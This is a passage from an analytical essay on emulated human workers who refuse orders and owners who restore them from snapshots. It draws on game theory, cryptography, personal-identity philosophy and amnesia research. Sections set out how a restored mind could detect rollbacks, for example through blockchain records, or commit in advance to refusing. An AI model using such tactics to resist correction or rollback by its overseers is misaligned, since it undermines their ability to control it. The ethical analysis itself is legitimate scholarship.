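After each attempt, the owner can change the order, the conditions or the snapshot, while the worker starts again knowing no more than before. However, a worker who expected to be restored might prepare for it.

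This makes the repeated-attempt formula underestimate what an owner could achieve. Suppose there are ten ways to word an order, and the worker complies with nine of them 5 percent of the time and with the other 50 percent of the time. An owner who tried each wording ten times would use 100 attempts. The best wording would succeed about five times, and each of the others less than once on average, so the owner could probably pick it out. After that, the owner would need two attempts on average to get the same snapshot to comply, instead of 20. The worker's disposition would not have changed, but the owner would have found a wording that this person is more likely to accept. For the accountant, there may be no such wording unless it conceals that the accounts are false.

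Repeated runs could also show what causes the resistance. The owner might start ten copies from day 0 and vary the day on which each receives a particular order. If they all refuse on the day they receive it, the cause is probably a standing disposition. If they refuse without any special order, mostly after two or three months, the cause is probably something that builds up over time. If two refuse and the other eight keep working under the same conditions, chance plays a large part. If the refusals stop when the owner keeps a certain colleague away, that colleague was probably persuading the copies to refuse. With only ten copies, the patterns would often be unclear, and causes can combine.

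To find out when a cause took hold, the owner could start copies from successive snapshots and see how often each group refuses. The software-testing company Antithesis uses a similar method on computer programs. It estimates the probability of failure from each saved point, and a sharp rise between two neighbouring points shows that the fault occurred between them. An engineer who used the method on the MongoDB database found it helpful but not sufficient, because it pointed to a part of the program that the engineer already suspected and did not identify the fault. An owner might likewise learn that something on day 61 made a refusal likely without learning what it was. If a grievance grew a little each day, the estimates would show no sharp rise.

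An owner who prevents refusals also learns less about them. If a worker is restored on day 20, the owner learns only that it would have lasted at least 20 days. Fox considers an operator who knows the general shape of the failure curve but has to learn its time scale. An owner with a new kind of worker would know neither. A single refusal on day 90 is compatible with all three rows of the table, and the owner would need to know which row applied before choosing a schedule. The owner could get a much better estimate by running twenty copies, but would have to let every one of them refuse.

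The results would apply only to that worker in the state the day-0 snapshot captured. If the owner later replaced it with a newer snapshot to keep what the worker had learned, the best wording and the best interval might change. The owner would then have to repeat the tests on a worker with more experience and possibly the beginnings of a grievance.

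## What a worker who expects to be restored can do

A restored worker keeps any decision it had made when the owner saved the snapshot. A worker who expects to be restored can therefore decide how to answer an order before hearing it, and may also be able to protect its own software.

### One answer for every request

In game theory, a decision maker has imperfect recall if it forgets something it once knew. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, illustrate an extreme case with an absent-minded driver. Before setting out, the driver plans his trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is because he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

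A plan to exit at every intersection earns 0, and a plan to continue at every intersection earns 1. The driver can do better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability p each time, his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p²

The first term is for getting home, which requires continuing once and then exiting, and the second is for the motel. The payoff is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3.

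*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines absent-mindedness as being unable to tell whether one has faced the same decision before. A restored worker is in this position if the owner loads the same snapshot and repeats the order. The worker seems to be hearing the order for the first time, even if it has already refused 99 times. It therefore cannot plan to refuse 99 requests and accept the hundredth, or to hold out until the owner is nearly out of patience. It is equally inclined to refuse every request. One advantage for the worker is that a hundred refusals don't tire it as they might tire a human striker.

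You can work out the driver's best policy in a few lines of algebra. But Tewolde and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of situations grows. A worker who might receive hundreds of kinds of order would probably need a simple rule, such as never signing false accounts.

### How often the worker has to refuse

Suppose each attempt costs the owner c, compliance is worth V, and the worker complies with probability q. The owner then needs 1/q attempts on average and spends c/q on them. Trying is profitable only if

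c/q < V

If V is 100 times c, a worker who refuses more than 99 percent of the time makes restoration unprofitable. The worker does not need to remember any earlier refusal or to refuse every time.

A low q keeps the owner from starting only if the owner knows that it is too low. An owner who at first thought every value of q equally likely would learn from each refusal and give up after 98. In those 98 attempts, a worker with a q of half a percent, well below the threshold, would still have about a 39 percent chance of complying at least once. The worker is therefore safer if the owner can learn its policy beforehand, for instance from how other copies have behaved.

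The threshold also depends on how quickly the worker refuses. Suppose compliance is worth as much to the owner as a day of running the worker costs, and running time is the only cost. If the worker refuses after an hour, the owner can afford 24 attempts, so the worker has to keep q below about 4 percent. If it refuses after a minute, the owner can afford 1,440 attempts, and q has to be below about 0.07 percent. A worker could try to raise the owner's costs by starting the job and refusing later. But the owner could take a new snapshot just before the refusal, so that further attempts would be short again, or might profit from the work the worker did before refusing.

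V may be much larger than the value of one worker's output. An owner who got one copy to agree to a long job could save that copy and start a thousand more from it, each already willing to begin. The owner can also vary the order between attempts, so the worker's chance of agreeing has to stay below the threshold even for the most persuasive wording the owner finds. If each attempt costs little and the job is valuable, the threshold could be far below 1 percent. The accountant who would never knowingly sign false accounts would still stay below it, but a worker who merely disliked the job probably would not.

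### Deletion and second thoughts

Even if restoration becomes unprofitable, the owner doesn't have to keep the worker running. The owner can delete it, leave it in storage or give the job to someone else. If another emulated accountant would sign the accounts at the first request, V is only what the owner saves by not switching, and the owner may give up on the first accountant very soon. The refusal policy would have stopped the restorations, but the first accountant would no longer be running. The policy is worth adopting only for a worker who prefers that outcome to complying.

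In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a short story written as a user manual, an emulated man tries to make himself worth keeping. His copies allow anyone to run his saved mind on published terms, which forbid torture and require contact with outside parties. The owner may roll a copy back only with its prior consent. Copies keep to the terms because the owner could slow them down or delete them, and because a good record encourages other people to run him. If an owner breaks the terms, the copy considers itself free and will probably look for another server.

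Publishing the terms deals with the owner who doesn't know q, since every owner can read in advance what the copies will do. It offers less protection against an owner who intends to cheat. According to the manual, an owner could in theory ignore the terms, but might face charges such as kidnapping or murder, depending on local law. No such law exists for emulations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that digital people will have no legal rights by default, and that almost nobody has tried to work out what protections they could have.

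The worker might also abandon its policy when the order comes. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver has this difficulty. At an intersection, he reasons that he may already have passed the first exit. If he had planned to continue with probability 2/3, he should put the chance that he is at the first exit at 60 percent. But the best plan from that point on is then to continue with probability only 1/3. The only plan he would not revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for his original plan.

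Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox. The driver at an intersection controls only what he does there, so he should treat his choice at the other intersection as fixed. Exiting and continuing are then both worth 8/5 to him, so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning plausible and neither valid in every case.

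Suppose a worker complies 1 percent of the time and its owner keeps restoring it until it does. The owner makes 100 requests on average, and only one of them is the first, so by Piccione and Rubinstein's way of counting, the worker should think there is a 99 percent chance that it has refused before. It might conclude that refusing is useless against such an owner, because its policy of refusing was meant to discourage the owner from trying, and once it hears the order it knows that this has failed. To keep refusing, it needs another reason, such as objecting to the task itself or wanting owners of its other copies to see that it does not give in.

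People seem to depart from their plans in situations like the driver's. In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (Levati, Uhl and Zultan, 2013), 144 students planned how often to continue on a series of road maps. They then saw each map twice among 144 decisions, usually too many for them to remember whether they had seen a map before. On maps with the driver's conflict, they continued only 69.0 percent as often as they had planned. The figure was 85.1 percent in a version where the experimenters randomly decided which choice counted for which intersection, so that remembering could not help. The stakes were small, at most 63 cents for a trip, and taking an exit is very different from giving in to an owner, so these percentages are weak evidence of how far a worker would depart from its plan, or in which direction. But if complying with one request in a hundred is enough to make restoration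 worthwhile for the owner, even a small departure could matter.

### A right to a single timeline

A worker could avoid relying on its own resolve if its software would not run twice from the same point. The AI researcher Paul Christiano sketched how this might work in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), though one commenter called the essay a fun cryptography problem rather than a serious plan.

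Christiano would first put the person in a private virtual home and encrypt both using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that others can run it but not read or usefully alter it. This stops an owner from tampering with the person's mind or senses, but not from loading an old snapshot. An owner could try a billion different inputs on the same snapshot until one produced the desired response. Even somebody who was cautious in most situations might be less careful in one, and the owner could continue from there. No program on an ordinary computer can prevent this by itself, because a copied file contains no trace of what happened to the original afterwards.

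Christiano therefore proposes what he calls the right to a single timeline, under which nobody may copy people or return them to an earlier state without their permission. To enforce it, he adds a small tamper-proof device that holds a secret key and a counter. Whenever someone sends the person an input, the device signs the input together with the current count, then raises the count by one. The person's software checks the signature and advances only if the count is one higher than the last count it accepted.

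Suppose an owner saves a protected worker after input 1,000, and the worker refuses at input 5,000. The saved worker expects input 1,001 next, but the device will no longer sign any input numbered below 5,001. The owner could replay the 4,000 inputs that the device has already signed, but if the software also reproduced the worker's random numbers, the worker would refuse again at input 5,000.

Christiano also describes a simpler device that holds two secrets and can reveal only one of them. Each step would use up 100 of these devices, with the input determining which secret each one reveals. Repeating a step with a different input would require secrets that the devices can no longer reveal. A third version uses a small quantum computer in place of trusted hardware. Christiano thinks this version has at least an 85 percent chance of working, though it needs further analysis.

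The slowdown from obfuscation is a serious obstacle. With present methods, a program would run slower by a factor of something like ten billion. Christiano would not be surprised if better techniques reduced the factor to two, but he thinks 10 or 10,000 is also plausible, and he expects most digital people will never have the protection. Even a factor of two would matter in the economy Hanson expects, where competition pushes wages close to the cost of running a worker, because a protected worker would cost twice as much to run as an unprotected rival.

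The protection also has to be in place before anyone else obtains a copy, because an owner who already holds an unprotected scan can run that instead. Christiano's plan includes destroying all unprotected copies, which the person would have to arrange while they still controlled them.

Commenters on the essay pointed out that the device would also block honest backups. If a hardware failure destroyed the running person, a backup would be useless unless somebody had kept every signed input since it was made. Trusted outsiders could be allowed to certify the loss and authorize a fresh start, but the person would still lose everything since the backup, and an owner might stage an accident to get a fresh start. The protection also doesn't prevent deletion, and an owner who cannot use a worker has little reason to keep it. Its defenders replied that such an owner would have no reason to start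 the worker at all, and that never being started was better than extreme coercion. Another commenter suggested that the owner could train a model on the worker's past responses to predict its reactions without rewinding anyone.

### What cryptographers have proved about resetting

Cryptographers met a version of this problem in smart cards. Some cards return to their starting state when someone disconnects the power, and a dishonest card reader can exploit this. In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) studied what a device can safely prove about itself when an adversary can reset it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. All the zero-knowledge proofs known at the time failed if the verifier could reset the prover and make it reuse the same random numbers.

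One of their examples works with small numbers. All arithmetic is on remainders after division by 77. The prover wants to show that 23 has a square root without revealing that the root is 10 (10² is 100, which leaves 23). It picks a random number, say 4, and announces its square, 16. The verifier may then ask either for the random number, 4, or for the random number times the root, 40. It can check either answer, and neither alone reveals the root. A prover who didn't know the root could prepare for one question but not both, so after enough rounds with new random numbers the verifier is convinced. But if the verifier resets the prover after the first answer and asks the other question, it gets both 4 and 40, and dividing 40 by 4 gives the root. Real systems use numbers far too long for anyone to find the root by trial and error.

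The prover made no mistake in either run, since each answer was safe by itself. Emulated workers could be exposed in the same way. Suppose a worker has a private minimum wage and accepts any offer above it. An owner who restored the worker and changed the offer each time could find the minimum among 1,000 possible figures in about ten attempts, and the worker would remember at most one of the offers.

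Canetti and colleagues proved that a prover can be safe from this if a standard problem in number theory is as hard as cryptographers believe. Their zero-knowledge proofs reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved, even when the verifier resets the prover many times. The proofs cover every statement in NP, a large class whose true statements all have proofs that a computer can check quickly. The prover needs no memory of earlier runs and does not know that anyone has reset it. Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues later worked on protocols that stay secure when either side can reset the other, in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*.

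No design can also let a prover that can be reset safely prove that it *knows* a secret, as opposed to proving that a statement is true. Cryptographers define a proof of knowledge as one from which the secret can be extracted by repeating runs with the same random numbers, and a verifier who can reset the prover can do this. Many identification schemes for smart cards relied on such proofs, so Canetti and colleagues suggested basing identification on the truth of a statement instead.

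These results show that a party with no memory of being reset can still follow a rule that resetting does not defeat. They apply to a prover that exchanges a few kinds of message by an exact procedure, guards one precisely defined secret, and faces a verifier who has limited computing power and cannot open the device. A worker in conversation has no such procedure, and may reveal something with every sentence or be talked into changing its mind. The owner also holds the worker's entire state as a file, so unless the worker is encrypted as Christiano proposes, its secrets are safe only while nobody can read them from the file. A worker that gave every request the same refusal would come closest to the prover's security, but it would do no work.

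### Noticing the missing time

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no outside reminders, but a worker might have some. If its last memory is of the morning of day 0 and the calendar shows a date three months later, it may have been restored, or the owner may only have paused it. Better evidence of a restoration would be finished work in its own style that it does not remember doing, or colleagues who refer to conversations it cannot recall.

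The gap would be much smaller for a fast worker. At a thousand times human speed, ninety days of work take a little over two hours of outside time, which an owner could easily explain as maintenance. If the owner ran many copies at once, the gap would not grow with each attempt, so a copy could not use it to estimate how many others had refused. The owner could also set the clock back, though on a shared project they would also have to alter the files and keep colleagues away.

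One commenter on Christiano's essay proposed a more reliable check. The worker would regularly post a fingerprint of its current state to a blockchain, a hard-to-forge public record that many computers extend. After a restoration, it would find entries in its name that it did not remember making. The owner might show it an old copy of the record that ended on day 0. To guard against this, the worker would post a new entry and refuse to continue until others had added many blocks after it. The owner could fake those blocks only with a great deal of computing power.

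All this depends on a connection that the owner controls. The fictional LoadBear refuses to work without uncensored access to at least one of seven outside bodies, including the government of Canada. A worker could likewise treat a missing connection as a sign that it has been restored, and refuse to start. But it would have to refuse every time, because an owner could keep restoring it until it agreed to work without one.

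A worker who found forty forgotten refusals in the record would no longer be in the absent-minded driver's position. It could estimate what the owner had already spent and how much longer the attempts were likely to last, and it could answer the forty-first request differently from the first. The record might also make the worker lose hope, so an owner might choose to reveal it.

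## Whether restoration is death, forgetting or punishment

How much a worker has to fear from restoration depends on whether the worker would survive it. The worker who starts again from day 0 could be the same person with a three-month gap in memory, or a new person replacing one who has died. The answer also matters to the owner, because it affects whether a worker can agree to restoration in advance and whether the threat would frighten anyone.

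### Losing an evening

The main argument for calling restoration forgetting comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) argues that a person's continued existence consists of physical and psychological continuity and nothing deeper. On this view, what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological links to the person now. Some links are direct, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and others are chains of direct links. The links can have any cause, so Parfit thinks that if a machine destroyed his body and built an exact replica on Mars, this would be about as good as ordinary survival.

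Parfit also considers a case in which the replica, like a restored worker, is a copy of an earlier state. The machine makes the replica but leaves the original alive, with a damaged heart and only a few days to live. The replica is continuous with Parfit as he was that morning, but will remember nothing of the dying man's last days. In one variant, the machine makes the replica only after the original has died. Restoration has the same structure as this variant, since the worker who lives from day 0 to day 90 corresponds to the dying man, and the owner starts the replica from the day-0 file afterwards.

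Parfit compares these last days to the effect of real sleeping pills he had taken. He would stay awake for an hour after taking one, but in the morning he would remember nothing of the second half of that hour. If he made a decision in that time, he had to write himself a letter about it, and he once found such a letter under his razor. Few people would say that the man who wrote it died that night.

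Shulman similarly suggests that, on views that stress psychological similarity, deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy from the night before might be no worse than waking after a night of carousing with no memory of it. Shulman credits the idea to Hanson, who gave a party as an example in a later talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?* A guest who knows they won't remember the party could think "I'm about to die" or "I just won't remember what I did", and so could a short-lived copy. Hanson expects copies to adopt the second attitude because it helps them get along. Its usefulness would explain why the attitude spread, but wouldn't show that it is correct.

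These examples involve losing a few hours at most, and Parfit agrees that the length of the loss matters. If his replica matched him as he was ten minutes ago, he would regard its survival as about as good as his own. If it had split off forty years ago and lived its own life since, he would regard its survival as better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as his own survival. Losing three months falls between these cases, and Parfit's view implies no sharp line at which forgetting becomes death.

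### Killed and replaced

On the opposing view, each copy becomes a separate person once its experiences diverge from the others'. The worker who refuses on day 90 would, on this view, die when the owner stops it for good, and the worker restarted from day 0 would be a different person who shares its past only up to that day.

Suppose the owner starts the day-0 copy while the day-90 worker is still running. The two could meet and disagree about the job. Deleting the day-90 worker would then look like killing one of two people. In an ordinary restoration, the only difference is that the owner stops the day-90 worker before starting the copy. It is hard to see why that would make the deletion forgetting rather than killing.

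Parfit would agree that the order makes little difference, but would draw the opposite conclusion. He thinks a dying man who talks to his replica by intercom still has almost everything that matters in survival, as long as their lives overlap only briefly. He admits that this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe. The dying man has to direct his concern back to the moment the replica split off, and then forward along the replica's life. A worker facing restoration would have to do the same.

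Recent writing on uploading is also divided. Wang (2026) argues that if an uploaded mind is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me", because consciousness depends on the concrete conditions in which it exists and abstract replication cannot sustain it. This argument would also seem to count against reloading a mind from a file. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) concludes that people can still hope to survive as uploads even if there could be several copies.

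Kent (2019) warns in *Replication Ethics* against treating the question of personal identity as settled. Before genetics, people in some societies might reasonably have thought that being a child's father meant no more than acting as one. The discovery of DNA then revealed a further fact about fatherhood that many people and legal systems care about. A future science of consciousness might likewise reveal a further fact about personal identity.

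Kent mainly asks whether running the same emulated life many times is worth more than running it once. A similar question arises about harm, because an owner who restored a worker twenty times might have killed twenty people or ended one life twenty times. Kent's repeated lives are easier to count as one because they are identical down to the random numbers, whereas a restored worker's attempts would usually differ.

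### How old the snapshot is

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that death might become a matter of degree. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), a conscious robot called Shriya dies in a parachuting accident and returns a week later from a five-month-old backup. She feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel compares this to a video-game character who "dies" and returns to a save point. If Shriya's last backup dated from when she was five, the accident would be much more like death, because the child would probably grow into a very different person.

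The backup's age also affects what the restored Shriya owes to others. If the original promised in July to give lectures in China, Schwitzgebel thinks the restored Shriya should perhaps keep that promise, but maybe not if the backup were five years old. By the same reasoning, a worker who had promised colleagues to join a strike might still owe them something after being restored from a three-month-old backup.

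In *New in Draft: Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel raises the possibility that what matters is how much the dead person differs from the replacement. For a fast worker, the snapshot's age should then be measured in subjective time. At a thousand times human speed, a snapshot saved yesterday is almost three years old to the worker. The difference could also be large after a short time. If the accountant discovered last week that the company was laundering money and resolved to stop it, going back eight days would remove the conviction the accountant cared about most, even though it would remove very little experience.

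Schwitzgebel also asks whether an independent life matters in itself. If two copies separated twenty years ago and lived almost identical lives, the death of one might still be much like an ordinary death, partly because the people close to that copy loved it and not the other. Colleagues who befriended the worker during the three months might feel that restoring the snapshot had not brought their friend back.

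Frequent restoration is an awkward case for these accounts. If an owner restored a worker every night, each restoration would erase one day, which is a small loss on either Parfit's view or Schwitzgebel's. After ten years, though, the worker would have lost ten years of experience and would still be living the first day after the snapshot.

### What philosophers believe

Surveys of philosophers show no consensus on whether a person survives being emulated or rebuilt. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,016 of them answered a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54 percent accepted or leaned toward the view that the person dies, and 27 percent that the person survives. Of the 1,575 who answered a question about a teletransporter, which rebuilds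 a person from new matter, 40 percent favored death and 35 percent survival. In the 2009 survey, 36 percent of 931 philosophers favored survival and 31 percent death, according to Carroll's *Who Are You?* (2009). PhilPapers warns against comparing its 2020 figures with those from 2009, because the two surveys covered different populations.

Neither question quite fits restoration. A teletransporter's passenger loses no memories, so someone who thinks the passenger survives might still doubt that a worker survives losing three months of memories. The uploading question also mixes identity with consciousness, because a philosopher who thinks an emulation would feel nothing would naturally answer "death". Only 39 percent of those asked in 2020 leaned toward thinking that some future AI systems are conscious. Emulated workers would probably have different views from philosophers in general, because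 people who expected to survive scanning would have been more likely to volunteer for it.

### Charges against the owner

Bradley and Saad bring ten moral charges against the company that builds Emma. Two bear directly on restoration, and one of these is wrongful destruction. They allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, but say that the company also deletes whole copies of Emma and leaves nothing of them. Restoration is hard to classify as either memory erasure or deletion, because the owner discards the worker's entire current state, as in a deletion, but ends up with the same mind that perfectly erasing three months of memories would have produced.

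An owner might plead self-defence if the worker threatened sabotage. Bradley and Saad compare a similar plea to assassinating innocent scientists because someone could misuse their abilities, and add that the company itself created the danger by making Emma. The plea would be weaker still against a worker who had only refused an order. The owner would have a better defence if it archived the day-90 state instead of deleting it, since this would pause the worker rather than destroy it. But Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys such backups, and an owner who never intends to run the refusing worker again has no good answer.

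The other charge is brainwashing. When Emma starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems, the company deletes the belief to keep her from fighting back. Restoration lets the owner decide which of the worker's beliefs last. An owner could object that it implants nothing and only returns the worker to beliefs it held before, but a worker that can keep new conclusions only when its owner likes them is not free to change its mind.

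The owner could also try to compensate the worker with a pleasant life. Bradley and Saad object that good treatment does not cancel a wrong, and that a benefit to one person cannot make up for a wrong to another. If the restored worker is a different person, treating it well cannot compensate the one who refused. The owner might also claim that less scrupulous rivals would otherwise take over the market. Bradley and Saad reply that when companies all reason this way, they help to create the race they fear.

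### Consent from an earlier self

The owner's most promising defence is that the worker agreed to be restored. On day 0, a willing worker might sign a statement asking the owner to restore it if it ever refused to continue working. On day 90, it refuses and asks the owner to ignore the statement.

Parfit describes a similar conflict. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He signs a document that will transfer the land unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard her husband as only a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might plausibly feel bound to the young man and believe that the older one cannot release her from the promise.

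An owner could claim to be loyal to the day-0 worker in the same way. But the wife only declines to help her husband keep some land, while the owner would end the day-90 worker's life or erase three months of it. Parfit also mentions the objection that people can bind only their present selves, which counts against the owner on either view of identity. If the day-90 worker is the person who signed, it can withdraw its consent. If it is someone else, the signer had no authority to agree on its behalf.

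The owner might argue that the day-90 worker is not of sound mind. Parfit accepts that a friend he has asked never to give him cigarettes may refuse when he begs for them, because addiction clouds judgement. He says extreme stress can raise the same problem, and a worker might be under such stress after three exhausting months. But the accountant's judgement is better informed on day 90 than on day 0, because it has since found evidence of money laundering.

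Bradley and Saad have several objections to relying on Emma's consent. She cannot consent beforehand to the process that makes her able to consent, and the company deceives her too much for her consent to be informed. They would also demand unusually strong evidence of consent when a company has engineered that consent and the treatment is harmful and mainly benefits others. Finally, her mind changes so much that her agreement at one stage does not show that she still agrees later. The first objection is weaker for an emulated worker scanned from one volunteer, who could have agreed as an ordinary adult before the scan. The last is stronger, because the owner knows the worker has changed its mind and is restoring it for that reason.

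Some workers might keep agreeing. Shulman imagines someone like a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. If such a worker still agreed on day 90, its consent would be hard to dispute, but it would also be less likely to refuse orders.

An owner might also try to create minds that welcome restoration. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft designed to want to plunge into the sun. One objection is that its makers give it no opportunity to reflect on its values and change them. The same objection would apply to an owner who restored workers whenever their values changed.

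The restored worker may approve of what the owner did. Its approval is weak evidence that the owner did nothing wrong, because the restored worker does not remember what the day-90 worker stood to lose.

### Restoration as a threat

A restored worker does not remember the penalty, so restoration can deter only a worker who knows about it beforehand. How strongly it deters that worker depends on what the worker expects to lose.

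A worker who thinks restoration is death faces something close to a death penalty for refusing, while one who thinks it is forgetting faces the loss of three months' memories. That loss may be unwelcome, but it is much less frightening, and it might even be attractive if those months were miserable. Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya falling into a deep depression and ending her life in the hope that a new Shriya, restored from before the depression, will be happier. An exhausted worker might refuse an order in the hope of a similar fresh start.

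The owner has to choose between easy consent and strong deterrence. Workers who think restoration does them little harm are likely to be the most willing to agree to it, but they also have the least reason to fear it.

A worker could be convinced that restoration is only forgetting and still fear it. Parfit found that his arguments made death seem less bad, but he expected never to lose all his doubts. He compared the fear he might feel in the teletransporter to the fear of looking down from a skyscraper when he knows he is safe.

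Restoring workers on a schedule weakens restoration as a threat. If the owner restores a worker every 20 days whatever it does, refusing at the start of day 20 brings restoration forward by at most one day. Even a worker that regards restoration as death has little to lose by refusing then, because it expects to die that evening anyway.

The owner could instead threaten to punish the restored worker, for instance with longer hours. This threat would most affect workers who see restoration as forgetting, because they would expect to work those hours themselves. A worker who expected to die might care about its successor only as much as it would about a twin.

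The restored worker could argue that it did not deserve the punishment. In Schwitzgebel's example, the original Shriya is backed up in March and commits crimes in July. If someone had immediately installed the backup in a second body, the second Shriya would not be responsible for what the first did in July. The restored Shriya can argue that her case differs only in the delay before installation. A restored worker could make the same argument about a refusal or sabotage on day 90.

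Parfit thinks loss of memory alone does not seem enough to excuse a crime, and that changes of character matter more. For example, a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner may no longer deserve punishment for injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. The restored worker's character may be very similar to that of the worker who refused, and in that case a change of character could not excuse it. But someone who forgets a crime did once decide to commit it, while the restored worker's memories and intentions all come from before the decision to refuse. Parfit also notes that a dangerous character might justify detaining someone who deserves no punishment. An owner could likewise watch the restored worker closely because of its dispositions, without blaming it for what happened on day 90.

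The question of which copies to punish for one copy's crimes goes back at least to Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay argued that excusing the restored Shriya would invite abuse, because an original who did not mind being replaced could commit crimes and then switch to a version of herself who was not liable. An emulated worker has less opportunity to do this, because the owner decides when to restore it. But a worker who expected to be restored anyway might sabotage the project, believing that its successor would not be liable.

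Knowing about the threat in advance may not deter the worker either. Suppose the worker knew on day 0 that refusing would lead to restoration, and refused on day 90 regardless. The restored worker starts with the same knowledge and fears, so under the same conditions the threat will probably fail again. The owner could also prove to the worker that the threat was carried out, but this would show the worker that someone exactly like it had refused anyway.

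The example might have more effect on other workers, who keep their memories. If a colleague came back and no longer recognised them, they would know the owner's threat was real. Some might obey out of fear, and others might resist because they believed the owner had killed a friend.

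## Evidence from people who lose their recent memories

Nobody can return a living person to an earlier state, but some memory disorders have a similar effect. The closest case is transient global amnesia, a sudden loss of recent memory that affects three to eight people in 100,000 each year, most of them aged between 50 and 70. *Guideline “Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)” of the German Society of Neurology* (Sander, Bartsch and colleagues, 2023) puts the average episode at six to eight hours. During an episode, patients can hold new information for only 30 to 180 seconds, and they often can't recall the preceding hours or days. They are awake, know who they are, and can still cook or drive a car. But every few minutes they forget what they have just said or heard, and are left with the same older memories.

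### The same questions every few minutes

Patients with transient global amnesia ask the same questions again and again. *Transient Global Amnesia*, a review for family doctors (Sealy, Tiller and Johnson, 2022), gives "Where am I?" and "How did I get here?" as typical examples. Some patients repeat a question with the same wording, intonation and gestures each time.

*Repetitive Questioning and Writing in a Patient with Transient Global Amnesia*, a case report by Koo, Kim and Nam in the Journal of Clinical Neurology, describes a 52-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with her husband. She kept asking why she was there and what the date was, although he had given her the right answers. She had also written repeatedly about the date her symptoms began, her worries about her younger sister's marriage, and her children's school and grades.

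She recovered after about six hours. The next day the doctors asked her to write the same content again and compared it with what she had written during the episode. Her handwriting had been more cursive during the episode, but she had made no spelling or grammatical errors. The doctors did not measure how closely the repeated notes matched each other, so the case can't show that she used the same words every time.

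Her spoken questions are weak evidence about restoration, because almost anyone who found themselves in a hospital without knowing why would ask them. Her notes are better evidence, because few other people would have worried about her sister's marriage, and that worry came back several times in one episode. A restored worker would also start each run with whatever was on its mind when the owner saved the snapshot. Her husband's answers had no lasting effect, and an owner who talked a restored worker out of an objection would likewise have to do it again after the next restoration.

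*Like a rolling stone* (Moore and Turnbull, 2022) gives a better idea of how exact such repetition is, because it draws on transcribed recordings. The patient, GA, was 19 when surgeons removed a cyst from his brain and cut through part of the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. He has not been able to form lasting memories of events since. In the first of 56 weekly psychotherapy sessions, he described the same rich schoolmate three times. In each version the boy's father was both an oil sheik and a diamond miner, but the boy's birthday present changed from a Range Rover to a Hummer to a Ferrari. GA sometimes told such a story five or six times in a row, nearly always with small changes.

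An emulation restarted from the same state, with the same inputs and noise, would have named the same car each time. GA told the same story even though his brain was never in exactly the same state twice and, by the third telling, he had been talking to a stranger for some time. But Moore and Turnbull think he had rehearsed these stories, so some of the repetition may have been habit.

People with dementia often repeat themselves too, but the rate varies widely. *Exploration of verbal repetition in people with dementia*, which used records from an online symptom tracker, found that 90.8 percent of people tracking verbal repetition reported repeated questions, most often about upcoming appointments or the time or date. The median was five episodes of repetition a day, and the range was from one every two weeks to 624 a day. Forgetting makes repetition possible, but how often it happens must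 also depend on the person and on what prompts them.

Written records don't always convince people of what they have forgotten. Clive Wearing, an English musician with profound amnesia, kept a diary that hospital staff had left by his bed. His wife Deborah told Radiolab (2010) that he would look at his watch and write that at 10:06 he was awake for the first time. A minute later he would feel the same thing, write that he was now truly awake, and add a note to ignore the last entry. He rejected this evidence that he had been awake before, though it was in his own handwriting, because it didn't match his experience. A restored worker who found a record of its own forgotten refusals might also doubt it at first. Unlike Wearing, it could keep thinking about the record for as long as the owner let it run.

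### Choosing without recent memory

A refusal is a choice, so it matters whether people with amnesia still choose according to their own preferences. In *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (2019), Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues tested six patients with damage to the hippocampus and nearby tissue, along with 14 healthy people of similar age, education and verbal IQ. Participants first bid on various foods in an auction, which showed how much they valued each one, and then chose between the foods in pairs.

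The patients' choices clearly followed their own valuations, but the patients were less consistent than the healthy group and took almost twice as long to decide. The extra time did not improve their choices. In a second task, both groups judged whether a display of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow, and Bakkour and colleagues found no significant difference in speed or accuracy. The patients' difficulty was therefore specific to deciding what they preferred.

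Bakkour and colleagues suggest that healthy people use the hippocampus to compare options and imagine their outcomes. The patients may have tried to do the same, failed, and fallen back on a cruder sense of what they liked. The researchers do not commit to this explanation, but if it is right, much of the extra inconsistency came from the injury. A restored worker would have an intact emulated hippocampus and would lack only the memories formed since the snapshot, so there is no obvious reason for it to choose more erratically than it did the first time.

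The study supports the idea that a person's values can guide their choices with little help from recent memory. But it involved six patients choosing between foods, and nobody gave them an order they might have wanted to refuse. They also had much less at stake than an accountant deciding whether to sign false accounts.

### Dislike without a remembered reason

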